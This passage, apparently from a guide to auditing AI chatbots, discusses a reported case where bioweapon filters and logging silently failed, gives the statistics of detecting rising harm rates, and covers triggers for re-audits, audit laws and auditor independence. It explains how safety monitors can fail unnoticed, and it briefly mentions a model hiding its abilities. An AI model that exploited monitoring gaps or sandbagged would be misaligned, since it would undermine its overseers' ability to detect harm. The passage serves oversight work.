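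Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested the models. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so this traffic never reached any review.

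Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the 62, but finding none in a sample of 30 is still consistent with misuse in up to about 10% of the 378. Learning what the scan had missed would require checking a sample of unflagged messages. Anthropic concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

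A monitor that receives no records will report no harms, even if harms are occurring. The electricity company can detect this failure by sending a harmless test message, written to trigger the alarm, through every route into the chatbot each day. If any test message fails to trigger the alarm, the monitoring is faulty.

Privacy limits this work, because customers tell the chatbot about their debts, illnesses and evictions, and few expect a stranger to read it. The company should tell customers that staff may read conversations, remove names and addresses before anyone reads them, restrict access, and delete the transcripts after a fixed period. Each protection also weakens the audit. Software that removes personal details may also remove the customer's age or disability, which a reviewer needs to recognise a nuanced harm. If customers can opt out, those who do may differ from the rest. If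 the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, nobody can reopen an audit from last year. One compromise is to delete most transcripts quickly but keep a small random sample for longer, under stricter access rules.

### How long a monitor takes to notice a doubled rate

Suppose that after an update, dangerous advice about electrical equipment goes from occurring in 0.1% of the chatbot's conversations to 0.2%. The chatbot has about 19,000 conversations a week, so these cases rise from about 19 a week to 38. How soon will the company notice?

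Staff need to read enough conversations that a doubling stands out from chance. If they normally expect 10 harms in a period, they will find 16 or more only about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled they expect 20, and will find 16 or more about 84% of the time. An alarm that goes off at 16 is therefore a reasonable one, and the waiting time is:

weeks to notice a doubling ≈ 10 ÷ harms that staff normally find in a week

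If staff read 500 random conversations a week, they normally find one harm every two weeks, so the wait is 20 weeks. By then the chatbot will have given dangerous advice roughly 770 times instead of 385.

Watching the number of flags doesn't help much. With the scoring model from the earlier example, which wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, the company gets about 979 flags in a normal week and 997 after the harm doubles. Chance alone moves the weekly figure by up to 60 either way, and a tiny rise in the false-positive rate would look the same as the doubling.

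Reading the flagged conversations works far better. In 500 of them, staff would normally find about 10 harms, and about 19 after the doubling. They would have roughly a four-in-five chance of noticing the change within a week, with about two false alarms a year. But this works only for harms that the scoring model detects. If the update introduced a new kind of dangerous advice that the model misses, only the random sample could reveal it, so the company should split the reading between flagged and random conversations.

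Reading more conversations soon stops helping with rarer harms. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations happens about 10 times a year at this company. Even if staff read every conversation and missed nothing, they would need a year to notice that the rate had doubled. For a failure that could kill someone, the company can't wait for a trend and should investigate every case.

### When to repeat the audit

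Some changes make an old conclusion unreliable immediately, even if the monitored rates stay the same. The company and its auditors can list these changes in the audit report.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or new standing instructions | The chatbot may fail in different ways, and the scoring model may make different errors on its replies | The full set of tests, with the old version alongside for comparison |
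| A new tool, such as the power to disconnect a customer | A mistake that used to be bad advice becomes an action | Tests of everything the chatbot can now do, including when a customer misleads it |
| New users, such as customers of a firm the company has bought | The earlier sample did not include them | Interviews and close reading, then new counts |
| A new type of incident | The earlier auditors were not looking for it | A search of old transcripts for the same failure |
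| A year with none of the above | Small changes add up, and customers find new uses | A fresh random sample, then whatever it suggests |

Someone should be responsible for the list of triggers. The release checklist should include them, because the engineer who gives the chatbot a new tool may not know that an audit report exists. A company will also be tempted to call a new model a minor update. METR's reasoning suggests asking whether a change weakens any of the grounds for the auditors' conclusion.

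### What the rules require

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable that Stan sets out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December audit requirement by signing a contract with an auditor.

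State laws go further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new measures in Illinois, California and Virginia. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of these, so it is not neutral. The table compares the audit measures, as the coalition describes them, with the incident-reporting laws and the European Union's Digital Services Act.

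| Rule | What it requires | What it settles about method |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary: an external auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Almost nothing |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Auditors' access, how long records are kept, and publication of results |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Working groups to set standards for auditors, and a state register; unregistered firms may not offer AI audits | Left to the working groups |
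| Virginia, HB 797 | A study of how to license AI auditors | Nothing yet |
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | What counts as an incident, but not how to look for one |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The same |
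| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly independent audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, at the company's expense | The most detail of these rules |

The European rules follow the methods of financial auditing most closely. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance and analyse inherent, control and detection risk before choosing their tests, which can include tests of algorithms. They then give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to the recommendations. The rules cover platforms and search engines, so they apply to AI mainly in systems that recommend or moderate content.

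Incident laws and audit laws are each incomplete without the other. A reporting deadline has no effect on an incident that nobody notices, and the hacking victims in Anthropic's tests had not noticed the incidents. The two state reporting laws also concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, so the electricity company would probably have nothing to report under either, even if its chatbot's advice led to a customer's death.

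### Who may audit, and who pays

The accord calls for independent assessments but does not define who may conduct them or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, since two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She gives the examples of a firm that evaluates controls it helped design, and a firm that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers take as a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the auditors' work.

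Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favour accredited firms would benefit its business. Her argument doesn't depend on that, and she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A large audit probably needs both. An accountant may know how to test whether a control operated all year but not how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and the reverse may be true of a machine-learning researcher.

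METR shows how complicated an auditor's independence can be. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study of research acceleration, but Anthropic provided its models for free for the analysis. Gyges, a newsletter writer critical of the arrangement, answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

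Anthropic has since changed the terms, announcing on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun. This removes one weakness of METR's October review, but Gyges's point about power still applies, because an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whether or not the company pays them.

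Paid auditors have the same problem. Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps accounting firms honest, and points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Andersen approved those accounts while Enron was paying it large fees for auditing and consulting, and its collapse came too late to protect Enron's shareholders.

Who can choose and dismiss the auditor may matter more than who pays. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could use it to hire auditors for a fixed term with guaranteed access. That would weaken the link between a favourable report and the next contract, but it would also be slower, and a regulator with little expertise might choose badly. A smaller step is to give the choice to a body inside the company that doesn't answer to the people launching the product. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit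 Trust already has the power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not used this power when the August report appeared.
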